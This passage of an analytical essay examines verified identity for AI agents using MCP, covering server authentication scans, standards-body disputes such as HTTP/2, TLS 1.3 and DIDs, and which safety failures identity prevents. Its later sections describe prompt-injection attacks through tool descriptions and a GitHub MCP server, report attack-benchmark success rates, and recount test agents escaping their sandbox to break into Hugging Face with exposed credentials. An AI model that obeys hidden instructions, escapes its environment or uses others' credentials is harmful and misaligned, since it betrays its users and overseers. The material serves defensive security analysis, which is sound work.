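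Two features of this arrangement would be worth copying. First, only the certificate authorities and log operators had much work to do, so millions of site owners got the improvement without changing anything. Second, the logs gave browser makers evidence against bad issuers. In 2015, they revealed that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had created a certificate for Google without permission. Google made Symantec log all its certificates, and after further problems the main browsers stopped trusting its old ones. Phone companies that give undeserved A grades have rarely faced penalties this severe.

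### What scans of MCP servers found

MCP's authorization rules are optional, so a scan of servers can show what operators do when they have a choice, but not what a mandatory rule would achieve.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest scan that distinguishes between types of authentication. The researchers, mostly at Fudan University, searched two databases of internet-connected machines and found 28,715 candidates. They tried to start an MCP session with each and confirmed 7,973 live servers.

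Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, report the newest figures and use the cleanest sample. They drew 1,000 entries at random from about 31,000 eligible ones in the official MCP registry and contacted the same addresses without credentials on 24 October and 24 November. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, compared servers on one commercial hosting platform, Smithery, with servers elsewhere.

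Two more scans come from security vendors, which sell protection against what they find. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) covers only open servers. An early count by Knostic, summarised in Anvilogic's *No Auth, No Control* (2025), found 1,862 exposed servers in 2025. For *Exposed by Design* (2026), the independent security researcher Padilla tested live servers for vulnerabilities.

| Scan | Date | Servers | Result |
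|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | November 2026 | 1,000 registry entries | 549 answered without credentials, 275 demanded them, 176 gave no clear answer |
| Padilla | July 2026 | 414 tested | 91.8% had no OAuth |
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 live | 40.55% no authentication, 29.00% static keys or tokens, 30.45% OAuth |
| Censys (vendor) | April 2026 | 12,520 open | No share, since it counted only open servers |
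| Sohail | June 2025, according to the paper | 76 reachable | 7 open, 63 demanded authentication, 6 failed to connect |

The percentages differ because the scans covered different populations. Of the registry entries with a clear result in November, two-thirds responded without asking for credentials, compared with two-fifths of servers in the Fudan scan. The registry lists servers that their owners want people to find, and a public weather service, for example, has no reason to require a login. Some of the 549 may also demand credentials once a client tries to use a tool, which Wang and colleagues didn't test.

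Padilla's 91.8% sounds much worse than it is, because a server without OAuth may still require an API key, and a researcher can run more tests on a server that anyone can access. His paper also reports 687 tools that give access to a command shell, the same number as the system-control services in the Censys scan. The match may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to rely on that count.

Not every open server is dangerous. Most of the servers in a random selection Zhou and colleagues examined were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database, where anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. Censys found about 90 servers advertising tools with names such as `run_command`, but it didn't call the tools, so some may do nothing.

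The figure for static keys is more relevant to Alice's company. Of the servers in the Fudan scan that required any authentication, 49% relied on a fixed key or token like the one she pasted into the invoice agent. Nobody has measured how many servers can identify both the agent and the account.

Servers that use OAuth can have security flaws, too. Zhou and colleagues fully tested 119 servers with OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. In 96.6% of them, the flaws involved dynamic registration, the older method that lets any client register itself. An attacker who registers a client with a misleading name may be able to trick a user into approving it and then gain that user's access. The sample wasn't random, since all 119 servers supported dynamic registration and the researchers had to exclude 316 servers that were behind strict company controls and may well be better run.

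Operators are also slow to update. Four months after the July 2026 release, 149 of the 549 registry entries that responded to Wang and colleagues supported it. Among the 523 that still accepted the older way of connecting, 120 replied with a version from before June 2025, when MCP began requiring clients to name the server a token is for. Login requirements changed little between October and November, when eight entries began requiring credentials and six stopped requiring them.

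There is even less evidence for A2A. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found only 310 valid agent cards, and no one has published a count of signed cards. The Agentic AI Foundation tells developers that "an unsigned agent card is a suggestion", but nothing happens to a company that publishes one. API Evangelist reviewed 65 published cards and found only ten readable. It attributes this to publishers getting no response when they put up a card, and so never learning that it is broken. By contrast, a website's operator learns of a broken certificate within minutes.

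### Who pays matters more than the wording

In *Protocol Success* (IETF RFC 5218), Thaler and Aboba (2008) examined why some protocols spread and others didn't. They concluded that the most important early factors are meeting a real need and being useful before the protocol is widely adopted. Adoption is most likely when the people who have to do the work also gain the most from it. Technical quality mattered surprisingly little at the start, and many protocols succeeded with weak security that had to be fixed later.

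MCP's first version fits this description well, since it had no login and was useful to a single developer the same afternoon.

It also explains most of the older cases. IPsec was useful only if both ends had it. Domain owners who adopt DNSSEC take a risk for the sake of other people. Phone companies sign calls for the benefit of other companies' customers. HTTPS started with a similar mismatch, but browser makers shifted some of the consequences of insecurity onto site owners, and Let's Encrypt made the secure option nearly free.

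Those two changes happened together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The Dutch discount suggests that lowering the cost can increase adoption a lot without any threat. Certificate Transparency is better evidence that enforcement works, because certificate authorities had little to gain from logging until browsers began to reject certificates without receipts.

IPsec shows that requiring a security feature in a standard doesn't ensure that people use it. DNSSEC was optional and did no better. An identity feature could go unused whether it is part of MCP's core or an extension if agent developers face no consequences for leaving it out.

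A feature can also be worthwhile without being adopted everywhere. Thaler and Aboba count a protocol as successful if many organisations use it, even if only inside their own networks. One example is DHCP, which assigns addresses to machines on a local network. Alice's employer can require agent identities on its own systems next month, even if no one else does. Her shopping agent is a harder case because it deals with companies that don't already know it.

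### Who could play the browsers' part for agents?

The obvious candidates to enforce security features are the applications most people use MCP through, such as ChatGPT and Claude. Arkko, a former chair of the IETF, argues in lecture slides that control over internet protocols has been moving to browsers and applications, which can change quickly, and gives the spread of encryption as one example. If the largest AI applications refused to connect to servers with badly configured OAuth, the flaws that Zhou and colleagues found would probably become much rarer. The applications could also reject authorization servers that don't send the issuer's name.

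That would make servers safer to connect to, but it wouldn't identify the calling agent to the server. Browsers check websites, but with agent identity the website or server must do the checking and the AI application must supply the proof. AI companies are therefore in a position more like that of the certificate authorities. A few of them could attach identities to millions of agents without users having to do anything, and Anthropic's early support for the Workload Authorization Grant is a step in that direction.

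Somebody still has to refuse agents that arrive without a credential. No single finance server or shop has enough influence, but a company that hosts or protects thousands of servers might. Sohail's results offer some support for this. Of the 56 reachable servers hosted on Smithery, 53 required authentication, 3 failed to connect and none was open. Of the 20 hosted elsewhere, 10 required it and 7 were open. Smithery puts one login system in front of every server, so developers who host there get authentication without building it. The sample is small, and careful developers may be more likely to choose Smithery, but the difference is large.

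Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in upgrades. Between October and November, 27 registry entries that had shown only the old version of MCP began to show the new one as well. Of these, 16 were under a single domain, so one operator's decision apparently accounted for most of these upgrades.

Cloudflare is the most powerful candidate for introducing identity checks. Its network carried 65 of the 76 servers that Sohail could reach, including those on Smithery. It could offer the checks as an optional setting or turn them on by default. Turning them on by default would be much more effective, but it would also give one company the power over access that EFF and others already object to.

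Agents do make it harder to encourage adoption through warnings. A browser can show a warning and let a person click through it, but an agent scheduling payments has nobody to read one, so the server has to accept or reject the request. A compromise that some of the critics might accept would be to require an identity only for payments or changes to records. That would give developers a reason to adopt the feature without shutting out everyone who hasn't.

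Whoever enforces the standard must also be able to drop a bad issuer. Otherwise agent identities could fail as the A grade on phone calls did, with the least careful platforms vouching for the most agents. Browser makers could act against Symantec because anyone could inspect the evidence in the logs, and because browsers still worked without Symantec's certificates. A server operator might find it much harder to stop accepting agents from OpenAI or Anthropic.

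### What data would settle it

The scans count all servers equally, so a forgotten demonstration server counts as much as a bank's. They also can't reach servers inside company networks, such as Alice's. A better measure would be the share of tool calls that carry a credential identifying the agent, with separate figures for calls that only read data and calls that change something. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cloudflare could each produce part of this from their own logs.

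Knowing how many servers check the agent credentials they receive would be just as useful. With the operators' consent, researchers could send each server a request with no credential, one with an expired credential and one with a credential issued for a different server. A server that accepts all three may support agent identity but does not enforce it, much as many IPv6 devices supported IPsec without using it.

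Wang and colleagues plan a third round around 24 December 2026. They could improve it with little extra work by recording which login method a server asks for when it refuses a request, since their published data currently shows only the refusal.

The best evidence would come from comparing a large platform that turned on identity checks by default with a similar one that left them off, using published figures from before and after the change. If use jumped on the first and stayed flat on the second, MCP's maintainers could reasonably keep identity in an extension and focus on persuading platforms to turn it on. If the extension had been available to big platforms for two years and none would require it, the case for making it a MUST in the specification would be stronger, although, judging by IPsec, someone would have to enforce that requirement.

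## What standards bodies do when members disagree about a feature

The people who write the specification have to agree to include a MUST before anyone can enforce it, and some of them build the agents that would have to comply. The IETF and the W3C have faced similar conflicts over wiretapping, encryption, tracking and identifiers. They have occasionally made unwilling members accept a burden, but more often they left the disputed part out and somebody else settled it.

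### Wiretapping, and a refusal

In 1999, an IETF group was working on a standard for telephone switches whose parts communicate over the internet. Many countries require phone companies to be able to tap calls for the police, and equipment makers had long built in features for this. Some participants asked whether the new standard should include these features.

The IETF's leaders put the question to everyone. They asked whether an industry consortium would do the work if the IETF refused, and whether the IETF should do it anyway to make sure someone did it securely. Nearly 500 people joined a mailing list on the subject, and 29 spoke at a meeting in Washington. Many spoke against doing the work and few spoke strongly in favour, but a sizable part of the room abstained in the show of hands.

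The IETF's two senior committees decided against adding wiretapping features to its protocols and published their reasons in a memo, RFC 2804 (IETF, 2000). Wiretapping laws differ between countries, so an international body is a poor place to turn them into equipment features. Such features also make a protocol more complex, which tends to create security holes even when nobody is tapping. The committees took no position on whether wiretapping is moral, because IETF participants disagreed about that.

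The IETF's refusal to standardize wiretapping didn't stop companies from building it. RFC 2804 had encouraged them to describe their methods openly so that others could look for flaws. Cisco wrote its own design for tapping internet traffic, and the IETF published it with a note explaining that such designs belong to individual vendors. In practice, the decision left wiretapping to the companies that had to obey wiretapping laws.

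### Mass surveillance as an attack

Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 revealed how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency and its partners were collecting. IETF participants discussed this at their meeting that November, and Farrell and Tschofenig's *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (RFC 7258, 2014) records their consensus that IETF protocols should, where they can, make mass surveillance much more expensive or impossible. "Attack" is a technical term here and implies nothing about motive. A spy agency and a criminal can use the same technique, and a protocol can't block only the criminal.

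RFC 7258 requires fairly little. People writing a specification need a good answer if someone asks how they considered mass surveillance, but they don't have to encrypt anything. The RFC also reassures network operators, who need to see some traffic to do their jobs, that making networks unmanageable would be unacceptable. Nobody had to change a product as a result, which probably made agreement easier.

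### HTTP/2 and compulsory encryption

Meanwhile, the group revising HTTP, the web's basic protocol, was arguing about whether HTTP/2 should require encryption, which would have forced people to make changes. The group had started from SPDY, a Google protocol that browsers used only over encrypted connections, and many members wanted the same for HTTP/2. Besides the Snowden leaks, they cited Firesheep, a tool that let anyone on a coffee shop's wifi take over other customers' accounts. Encryption would also stop machines between the browser and the website from interfering with messages they couldn't parse.

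Opponents replied that requiring encryption would be too onerous for some sites, which would need certificates and often have to change their pages to work over HTTPS. Nottingham (2013), who chaired the group, found strong agreement that the web needed more encryption but much less on how to get it. One option was to allow HTTP/2 only for `https://` addresses on the open internet. Another was to encrypt ordinary `http://` traffic without checking the server's identity, which would stop passive eavesdropping but not an impostor.

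The group relied on its charter to settle the matter, according to Nottingham's *Shepherd writeup*, his report to the IETF's leadership. The charter stated that the new protocol should meet its goals for "common existing deployments" of HTTP. Opponents of mandatory encryption argued that this ruled out leaving sites that couldn't use HTTPS on the old version, and the group accepted the argument. The charter predated the consensus on surveillance, but nobody had rewritten it. HTTP/2 therefore has an encrypted and an unencrypted form, and developers can choose which to support. Nottingham called the group's consensus on this "somewhat uneasy (but also pragmatic)".

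Browser makers then settled the question of encryption for almost everyone. When Nottingham wrote his report, one browser maker had said it intended to require encryption, while another was still interested in supporting the unencrypted form. daniel.haxx.se's *TLS in HTTP/2* (2015) explains that by March 2015, browsers used HTTP/2 only over encrypted connections. A site that wanted the faster protocol therefore had to get a certificate first. The post, by the developer of the download tool curl, calls the browsers' policy "gentle pressure".

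Nottingham thought this was the right division of labour, and wrote that the group's job was to "facilitate the tussle, not predetermine its outcome". Even the browser makers that planned to require encryption hadn't proposed putting that requirement in the specification. The approach worked because a few companies controlled how most people reached the web and wanted the stricter rule. It had much less effect outside browsers, and programs inside data centres can still use unencrypted HTTP/2.

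### Banks ask for a way into TLS 1.3

The IETF imposed a burden on some users with version 1.3 of TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS. Most of them were banks and other large companies that inspect encrypted traffic on their own networks.

Older versions of TLS let a client encrypt the secret for a connection with the server's long-lived key. A bank could copy that key to its monitoring devices, record the traffic and decrypt it whenever it wanted to investigate fraud or a fault. A thief who stole the key could do the same with years of recorded traffic. TLS 1.3 removed this method. The two sides now usually create fresh keys for each connection and delete them afterwards, so a stolen long-lived key won't decrypt old recordings. This property is called forward secrecy.

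Late in the work on TLS 1.3, a financial industry group called BITS asked for a way to keep decrypting traffic. In the first detailed proposal, the server would use the same supposedly temporary key for every connection and give a copy to the monitoring devices. Clients would need no changes, and the connection would look to them like ordinary TLS 1.3.

In July 2017, the chairs asked IETF participants to hum for or against working on the problem. Humming lets chairs judge the strength of opinion without counting votes. Russ Housley (2017), who co-wrote the proposal, reported that the room was evenly split.

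Critics had objected that clients wouldn't know about the decryption. Housley and Droms's *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter* (2018) therefore made the client opt in. The IETF (2018) minutes of a meeting that March show that this answered only some of the criticism:

- Ted Lemon warned that governments might require operators to hand over the keys, so clients would need to know everyone who was listening.
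- Stephen Farrell wanted a formal security analysis like the one TLS 1.3 had gone through. The presenters agreed that it was necessary but wanted to do it while the work went on.
- Kathleen Moriarty suggested limiting the option to connections between servers inside a data centre. The presenters refused, because some clients, such as payment terminals in shops, are outside it.

The chairs asked for another hum and found no consensus to adopt the draft, which expired that September.

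The proposal's supporters had another venue in ETSI, a European standards organisation with more than 850 members. In October 2018 ETSI published a variant with the reused key, called "Enterprise TLS". ETSI (2018) argued that data centres needed decryption for compliance and for detecting attacks, and that without the variant companies might stay on older, less secure versions of TLS. In December the IETF's security directors wrote to ETSI, objecting mainly to the name, which suggested that the IETF endorsed the variant (IETF, 2018). ETSI (2019) defended the design but renamed it Enterprise Transport Security.

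EFF was harsher and said the initials should stand for "Extra Terrible Security". It feared that public websites would also adopt the variant, by accident or on purpose, and pointed out that a company controlling its own servers can record what it needs there. But the banks' problem was real, and NIST (2025) later worked with companies on several standard-compliant ways to monitor TLS 1.3 traffic, including keys with a limited lifetime and devices that decrypt and re-encrypt traffic.

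The HTTP/2 and TLS 1.3 disputes had opposite results for the public partly because of who needed consensus. In HTTP/2, people who wanted a security requirement had to win agreement to add it, and they couldn't. In TLS 1.3, forward secrecy was already in the draft when the banks objected, so the banks had to win agreement to change it. Participants were evenly split, which was enough to keep the requirement. Supporters of agent identity are in the weaker position of having to win agreement for a new requirement, because the current specifications don't include one.

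### Do Not Track and the fight over defaults

Do Not Track was a one-line message, `DNT: 1`, that a browser sent with each request to ask websites not to track its user. Firefox added it in 2011, and other browsers followed. Also in 2011, the W3C set up a working group of advertising companies, browser makers and privacy advocates to turn it into a standard. In February 2012, the main US advertising alliance promised at a White House event to honour such a signal.

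The promise depended on few people using the signal. In mid-2012, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would turn it on by default. Advertisers replied that they would ignore the signal because a default expressed Microsoft's preference, not the user's. Roy Fielding, who edited the W3C draft and had helped found the Apache web server project, agreed that the default broke the draft's rules. He changed Apache's standard settings to discard the signal from Internet Explorer 10, but Apache soon withdrew the change.

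Microsoft also had a reasonable argument. Most people never change a setting, so leaving the signal off would also have made the choice for them. The draft tried to solve this with three states: the user objects to tracking, accepts it, or hasn't said. This was logical, but the signal then protected only people who sought out the setting.

The group also couldn't agree on what a website should do after receiving the signal. Privacy advocates wanted companies to collect much less data, while advertisers wanted to keep collecting it for several purposes and mainly stop using it to choose ads. In July 2013 the group's chairs rejected the advertisers' proposal as a basis for the work, and the alliance left two months later.

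The remaining members finished much of the specification, but websites had no duty to follow it. A California law made sites disclose how they responded to Do Not Track, and a site could comply by saying that it ignored the signal. Microsoft stopped turning the signal on by default in 2015. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted the signal or planned to, and published the specification as a note instead of a standard. Apple removed the setting from Safari soon afterwards because the signal could help trackers recognise a browser.

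Global Privacy Control, which a group of browser makers, publishers and privacy organisations launched in 2020, looks almost the same, with the browser sending `Sec-GPC: 1`. But users are making a narrower request, that the site not sell or share their data, and some US states give them a legal right to that. California requires businesses covered by its privacy law to treat the signal as a valid request. In August 2022, the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state's attorney general accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things.

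State rules also cover defaults. Colorado doesn't accept a signal that is on by default in software that came with the device, but it does treat choosing a browser that advertises privacy protection as a choice to send the signal. Advertisers in Colorado can't substitute their own rule, though people can still dispute whether the state's is right.

How closely agent identity rules resemble Do Not Track depends on who benefits from obeying them. A finance server protects itself by checking an agent's credential, so no law is needed to make it check. Privacy rules for the same credential would be much more like Do Not Track. If a specification said that shops MUST NOT share an agent's identifier, an online pharmacy could profit by ignoring the rule, and the agent's user would have no way to find out. Giving the agent a different identifier for each site would protect the user better, because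 it doesn't depend on the pharmacy's cooperation.

### Forty companies for, three against

The W3C's decision on decentralised identifiers (DIDs), the format KYA-OS uses, is the closest precedent for an agent identity standard. It is also one of the few cases in which someone with authority overruled the largest companies involved.

A DID looks like `did:web:shop.example`. The middle part, `web`, names a *method*, a set of rules for finding the identifier's public key. With `did:web`, a program fetches a file from a website, while some other methods look up a record on a particular blockchain. The core specification defines the record's format but doesn't standardise any method. A server that supports only `did:web` can't check an identifier that uses another method.

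In 2021, the working group asked the W3C's members to approve the core specification. Sporny (2021), one of the specification's editors, counted 40 member companies in favour and 3 against. The three were Google, Apple and Mozilla, which together made most of the world's browsers. A W3C member can file a formal objection, which the W3C must address even when the objector is heavily outnumbered.

Reed and Sabadello's *14C/ Formal Objections on the DID Spec*, notes from a discussion that October, reproduces the objections. Google argued that nobody could judge the core specification without the methods, and wanted the W3C to wait until at least three methods were ready too. Apple wanted at least one method that worked everywhere. Mozilla's objection, Çelik's *response to 'Call for Review'*, went further and asked for the specification to be sent back to an early draft. Mozilla argued that the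 registry of more than 50 methods gave people more incentive to invent another than to make the existing ones work together. It also objected that some methods relied on a single server, although the standard is for decentralized identifiers, and that others used blockchains that waste electricity.

Defenders replied that the W3C had approved a charter that excluded methods, and that the group had followed it. They compared DIDs to web addresses, which also have many types. Google accepted the comparison but noted that the first standard for web addresses itself defined ten types.

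Supporters were also angry about the timing. Sporny complained that the group heard of the objections only days before the poll closed, after two years of work. The complaint is more justified against Google and Apple than against Mozilla. Google noted in Le Hegaret's *Report for the DiD Formal Objections* (2022), an exchange with W3C staff, that Mozilla had opposed the group's charter in 2019, though without a formal objection. Apple had abstained and Google hadn't responded.

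W3C staff brought the two sides together in September 2021 without success, then considered having an experimental council decide the case. Sporny objected that companies on both sides held 7 of the council's 21 seats and that its members could choose whether to step aside. The decision eventually went to W3C's Director, Tim Berners-Lee, with Ralph Swick acting for him. On 30 June, W3C announced in *Disposition of comments and Director's decision on DiD 1.0* (2022) that the Director had overruled all three objections. W3C (2022) announced on 19 July that DIDs had become an official standard.

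The Daily Swig's *DID promises to give web users more control over their digital identities* quotes part of the Director's reasoning. He found that the group had shown people could implement the core specification. He called it "a feature, not a flaw" that many internet standards improve after publication, and said a technology's community should judge how long to use it before revising it. But he also asked the group to standardise some methods next and show that they worked together, which was much of what the objectors had wanted.

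That request caused another dispute. Grant (2023) formally objected to the group's next charter, arguing that choosing methods would mean "picking winners and losers" and would make a decentralised system more centralised. Another participant asked the W3C to drop methods from the charter. W3C's *Decentralized Identifier Working Group Charter* (2024) concentrated on maintaining the core and on *resolution*, a common procedure for looking up DIDs whatever their method. Under the charter, every feature is expected to have at least two independent implementations that work together.

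In 2025, supporters proposed a separate W3C group for methods. Sporny (2026) reported in February that the group still needed a member to volunteer as co-chair. The resolution procedure has progressed further, becoming a candidate standard in August, according to PPC Land's *W3C sets September 3 deadline for feedback on DID Resolution v1* (2026).

The ruling was fair to the working group, which had followed its charter. But the objectors now look largely right on the substance, because almost four years later the group meant to standardise methods didn't exist. Two companies that both adopt KYA-OS still can't check each other's agents unless they happen to support the same method.

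### The same disputes under MCP's rules

MCP's eight voting maintainers could end most of these arguments much faster, because they count votes and either Lead Maintainer can veto the result.

| Dispute | How it ended | What MCP's rules would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Wiretapping | Two IETF committees refused after a public debate | Five votes against, or one veto, would be enough to refuse |
| Encryption in HTTP/2 | No consensus to require it; browser makers did | Five votes could require it despite strong objections |
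| Inspecting TLS 1.3 | No consensus, so the text stayed the same | A four-four split would send the proposal back to draft |
| Do Not Track | The W3C stopped after years of disagreement | Maintainers could publish the signal but couldn't make websites obey |
| DIDs | The Director overruled three members | Five votes could approve it, and outside companies would have no formal objection to file |

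The TLS precedent applies quite directly to MCP, where a tie also leaves the text unchanged. Maintainers who want an identity requirement therefore need a fifth vote. If they get it, the voting rule would then favor them, because weakening the requirement later would also take five votes. Companies that lost could publish a variant, as the banks did through ETSI. If they kept MCP's name, LF Projects could use its trademark against them, whereas the IETF had to rely on a letter.

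Browser makers got sites to adopt encryption by bundling it with HTTP/2, a faster protocol that site owners already wanted. MCP's maintainers could likewise tie agent identity to a new feature that developers want, perhaps a standard way to make payments. The extra work would then fall on developers who were getting something in return, and existing tools, such as a weather server, wouldn't have to change.

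One of the better compromises for MCP is a required identity field that can hold any format of credential. The field would be easy to agree on because it postpones the choice of format. But it could lead to too many formats, as happened with DIDs, whose registry had about 112 methods when the W3C first approved the standard. The maintainers could avoid this by naming one format that every implementation of the field must support, while still allowing others. MCP's interoperability rule for stable extensions is already a step toward this.

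Other parts of these precedents don't transfer well. The IETF's refusal to build in wiretapping carried weight because hundreds of people from many countries had taken part in the debate. Suppose a government wanted every agent's credential to reveal its user to the police. MCP's eight maintainers could accept as easily as refuse within a week, and at least seven of them work for American companies, which the US government can pressure. Long debates at the IETF frustrate people who want a feature, but they also make it harder for a bad one to get approved.

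The Director's authority over the DID dispute is even harder to reproduce. Berners-Lee and Swick didn't work for any of the companies involved, and the W3C's process required them to publish the substance of the dissent and address it. Both of MCP's Lead Maintainers work for Anthropic, which sells agents and has already built support for one of the competing identity designs. If one of them vetoed a rival design from Google, the veto might be technically right and still look like Anthropic protecting its product. MCP already prefers a neutral decider when a working group deadlocks. The Lead Maintainers could extend that preference to their own vetoes on identity, and publish their reasons for any veto.

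## Which safety failures a verified agent identity would prevent

An identity feature makes agents safer only if it prevents a failure, limits the damage, or helps someone trace the failure afterwards. The table shows which of these effects, if any, a verified identity would have on each of seven failures, assuming that whoever receives a credential checks it and acts on the result.

| Failure | Effect of a verified identity | What the effect depends on |
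|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen token | Prevents it | The token has to be tied to a key that the thief doesn't have |
| Someone tricks a server into misusing its own authority | Limits it | The caller's identity and permissions have to reach the system that carries out the action |
| An impostor poses as a trusted server | Prevents it | The server needs the identity, and the client has to know which one to expect |
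| An agent has more permissions than it needs | Limits it, indirectly | Someone has to give the agent fewer permissions than its user |
| An agent obeys instructions hidden in data | Does nothing | Only narrow permissions limit the damage |
| A properly identified agent acts badly | Helps to trace it | Several parties have to keep records, and someone has to read them |
| An agent presents no identity | Does nothing | A server can prevent harm to itself by refusing such agents |

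Much of the benefit comes from safeguards that usually accompany an identity, such as a key that a thief can't copy or a short list of permissions. A company could adopt narrow permissions without giving its agents identities, or identify every agent correctly and still give them all far too much access.

### Stolen tokens and impostor servers

Adding the invoice agent's name to its access token wouldn't stop a thief from using the token, because the stolen token would include the name. Tying the token to a key, as DPoP does, would usually prevent the thief from using it.

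A verified agent identity could have blocked one method used in a real break-in. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents used credentials that Hugging Face's users had left exposed on the internet. Those credentials were genuine, but they identified people who had nothing to do with the test. The agents also exploited software flaws, which better credentials wouldn't have fixed.

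With an impostor server, the agent is the one being fooled. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that `postmark-mcp`, a package that let agents send messages through the Postmark email service, was secretly copying them to an outside address. Postmark hadn't made the package, so clients could have rejected it from the start if they had expected Postmark's signature.

But 15 earlier versions of the package had worked as promised. A user who knew the publisher was independent and trusted it would have seen a valid signature on the malicious version too. That signature would have correctly identified a publisher that had started to behave badly, so it would only have helped to trace the publisher.

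### Borrowed authority and excessive permissions

In security engineering, a "confused deputy" is a server that someone tricks into misusing its authority. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the story of a compiler, a program that turns code into software. The compiler was allowed to write to a folder that held the company's billing records. A user who had no access to those records gave the name of the billing file as the place to save output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

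The finance server could make the same mistake. Suppose it pays suppliers through its own account at the company's bank. The sub-agent, which is only allowed to read invoices, asks it to "test" a payment template, and the server sends real money. The bank receives a valid request from a customer it knows. The finance server may have recorded that agent 5077 asked for the test, but it never checked whether agent 5077 was allowed to make payments.

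A verified identity helps here only if a system along the way uses it to make that decision. Token exchange can carry the names of the user and the agent to the next service. But in October 2025, South found that MCP had no full standard for how a server logs in to the services behind it, and that developers often built their own method.

Excessive permissions are a more ordinary problem. In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated it with GitHub's MCP server. An attacker posts a message containing hidden instructions in a public software project. When the project's owner asks an agent to look through the messages, the agent follows the instructions and copies information from the owner's private projects into the public one. This can happen even when the owner, the agent and the server all have valid identities. A token limited to the public project would have prevented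 the leak.

Separate agent identities make such limits easier to set, since an agent that logs in as Alice can access everything Alice can. Only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, according to a figure cited by Otsuka and colleagues. Even those organisations may not keep permissions narrow. South expects that as agents multiply, users will face thousands of approval requests and start approving them by reflex.

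### What attack experiments tested

Most of the large experiments on MCP concern hidden instructions. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used 353 real tools from 45 working MCP servers. The researchers added a tool whose description contained an instruction, such as "read a private file before doing anything else", and then gave the agent an ordinary task. The attack could work even if the agent never ran the poisoned tool, because the model had already read the description.

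Researchers tried 1,312 malicious cases on 20 agent configurations. The attack worked best against OpenAI's o1-mini, with a success rate of 72.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more often than any other model, but in fewer than 3% of cases. These models are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents.

*MCP Security Bench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models with about 2,000 attack instances of 12 types. It ran more than 400 tools rather than simulating their output. Models that were better at using tools tended to be easier to attack, because they also followed the attacker's instructions more competently.

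*MCPSecBench* (Yang, Wu and Chen, 2025) tested 17 types of attack on applications from Anthropic, OpenAI and the coding company Cursor. More than 85% of the types worked on at least one of the three. This is a share of attack types, not a success rate for individual attempts.

The attacks in these experiments sort roughly as follows:

| Attack | Failure it belongs to | What a verified identity would change |
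|---|---|---|
| A tool's description contains hidden orders | Instructions hidden in data | Nothing, if the client already trusts the server |
| A tool's answer poses as a message from the user | Instructions hidden in data | Little; the host already knows the text came from a tool, but the model may ignore that |
| A tool or server takes a name close to a trusted one | Impostor server | Prevents it, if the client checks the key and not just the name |
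| Someone intercepts the connection to a server | Impostor server | Prevents it, and ordinary web encryption often does already |
| A tool asks for information it doesn't need | Excessive permissions | Nothing; the client has to withhold the information |
| A server changes its tools after the user approves them | Identified party acts badly | Shows who made the change |

*Breaking the Protocol* (2026) comes closer to testing an identity feature. Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios on five MCP servers, then added an extension that authenticates messages and makes servers prove which capabilities they are entitled to. The attackers' success rate fell from 52.8% to 12.4%, and the extension typically delayed each message by about 8 milliseconds.

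This is a large improvement, but it can't all be attributed to identity because the extension combined several defences. The extension also verified servers, while the proposals for MCP mostly concern the agents that call them. One weakness they studied was in Sampling, a feature that MCP's maintainers have since begun to retire.

None of these experiments measures what a thief can do with a stolen token, or what happens when servers refuse unidentified agents. An agent's own identity should help most against stolen tokens, but the case for this rests on reasoning about how the checks work and has little experimental support.

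### When people can see a verified name

The web has already tried verified names on a large scale. An extended validation (EV) certificate names the company behind a website. To get one, the owner pays extra and goes through checks that can take days or weeks. For years, browsers showed that name beside the web address, partly so that visitors would notice when a fake site didn't have it.

*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) analysed an experiment in Google's Chrome browser to see whether visitors noticed. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the company name from a random 1% of users on its main release and kept showing it to another 1%, with millions of installations in each group. The researchers, who all worked at Google, compared how often people left a page, submitted a form, let the browser fill in a credit card number or downloaded a file.

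Removing the name made no significant difference to most of these measures. People who could see the name were more likely to click on it, and removing it slightly reduced visits to one of the 20 most popular sites with EV certificates. In surveys of more than 1,800 people in the US and UK, the name didn't affect how comfortable respondents felt about logging in.

The experiment took the name off genuine websites, so it simulated only perfect copies of a site, not clumsy fakes with odd addresses. It also couldn't detect subtler caution, such as someone entering a throwaway password. Still, it tested the situation in which the name was supposed to help most, when everything else about a site looked right.

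The names on certificates could be unhelpful. Thompson and colleagues give the example of mint.com, a personal finance site whose certificate named "Intuit Inc.". In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and got a genuine EV certificate for it. The issuer had verified a real company, but a visitor could still have mistaken his site for that of the well-known payments company Stripe.

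Safari stopped showing the company name in 2018. In September 2019, Chrome moved it into a panel that users have to open, and Firefox did the same in October. EV certificates still exist, but most visitors now see no difference.

People overlook a name in the address bar, and Alice would probably also overlook one in an approval window saying that "Invoice Helper, verified by Example Ltd" wanted access. Identity features that depend on a person noticing a name will therefore probably achieve very little. This evidence is much less relevant to Alice's finance server, which can compare every agent's credential with a list and reject the ones that aren't on it.

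EV's other weakness also applies to software. The certificate was never meant to show that its holder was honest or safe, and agents are less predictable than companies. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, so a credential that verifies an agent's identity can't guarantee its behavior. Signed robocalls have a similar limitation, since a call can pass verification and still be unwanted.

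### The fake accounts on GitHub

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had an incident that fits two rows of the table. AISI could identify the agent, and the agent acted badly. The agent also presented no agent identity to the people it targeted.

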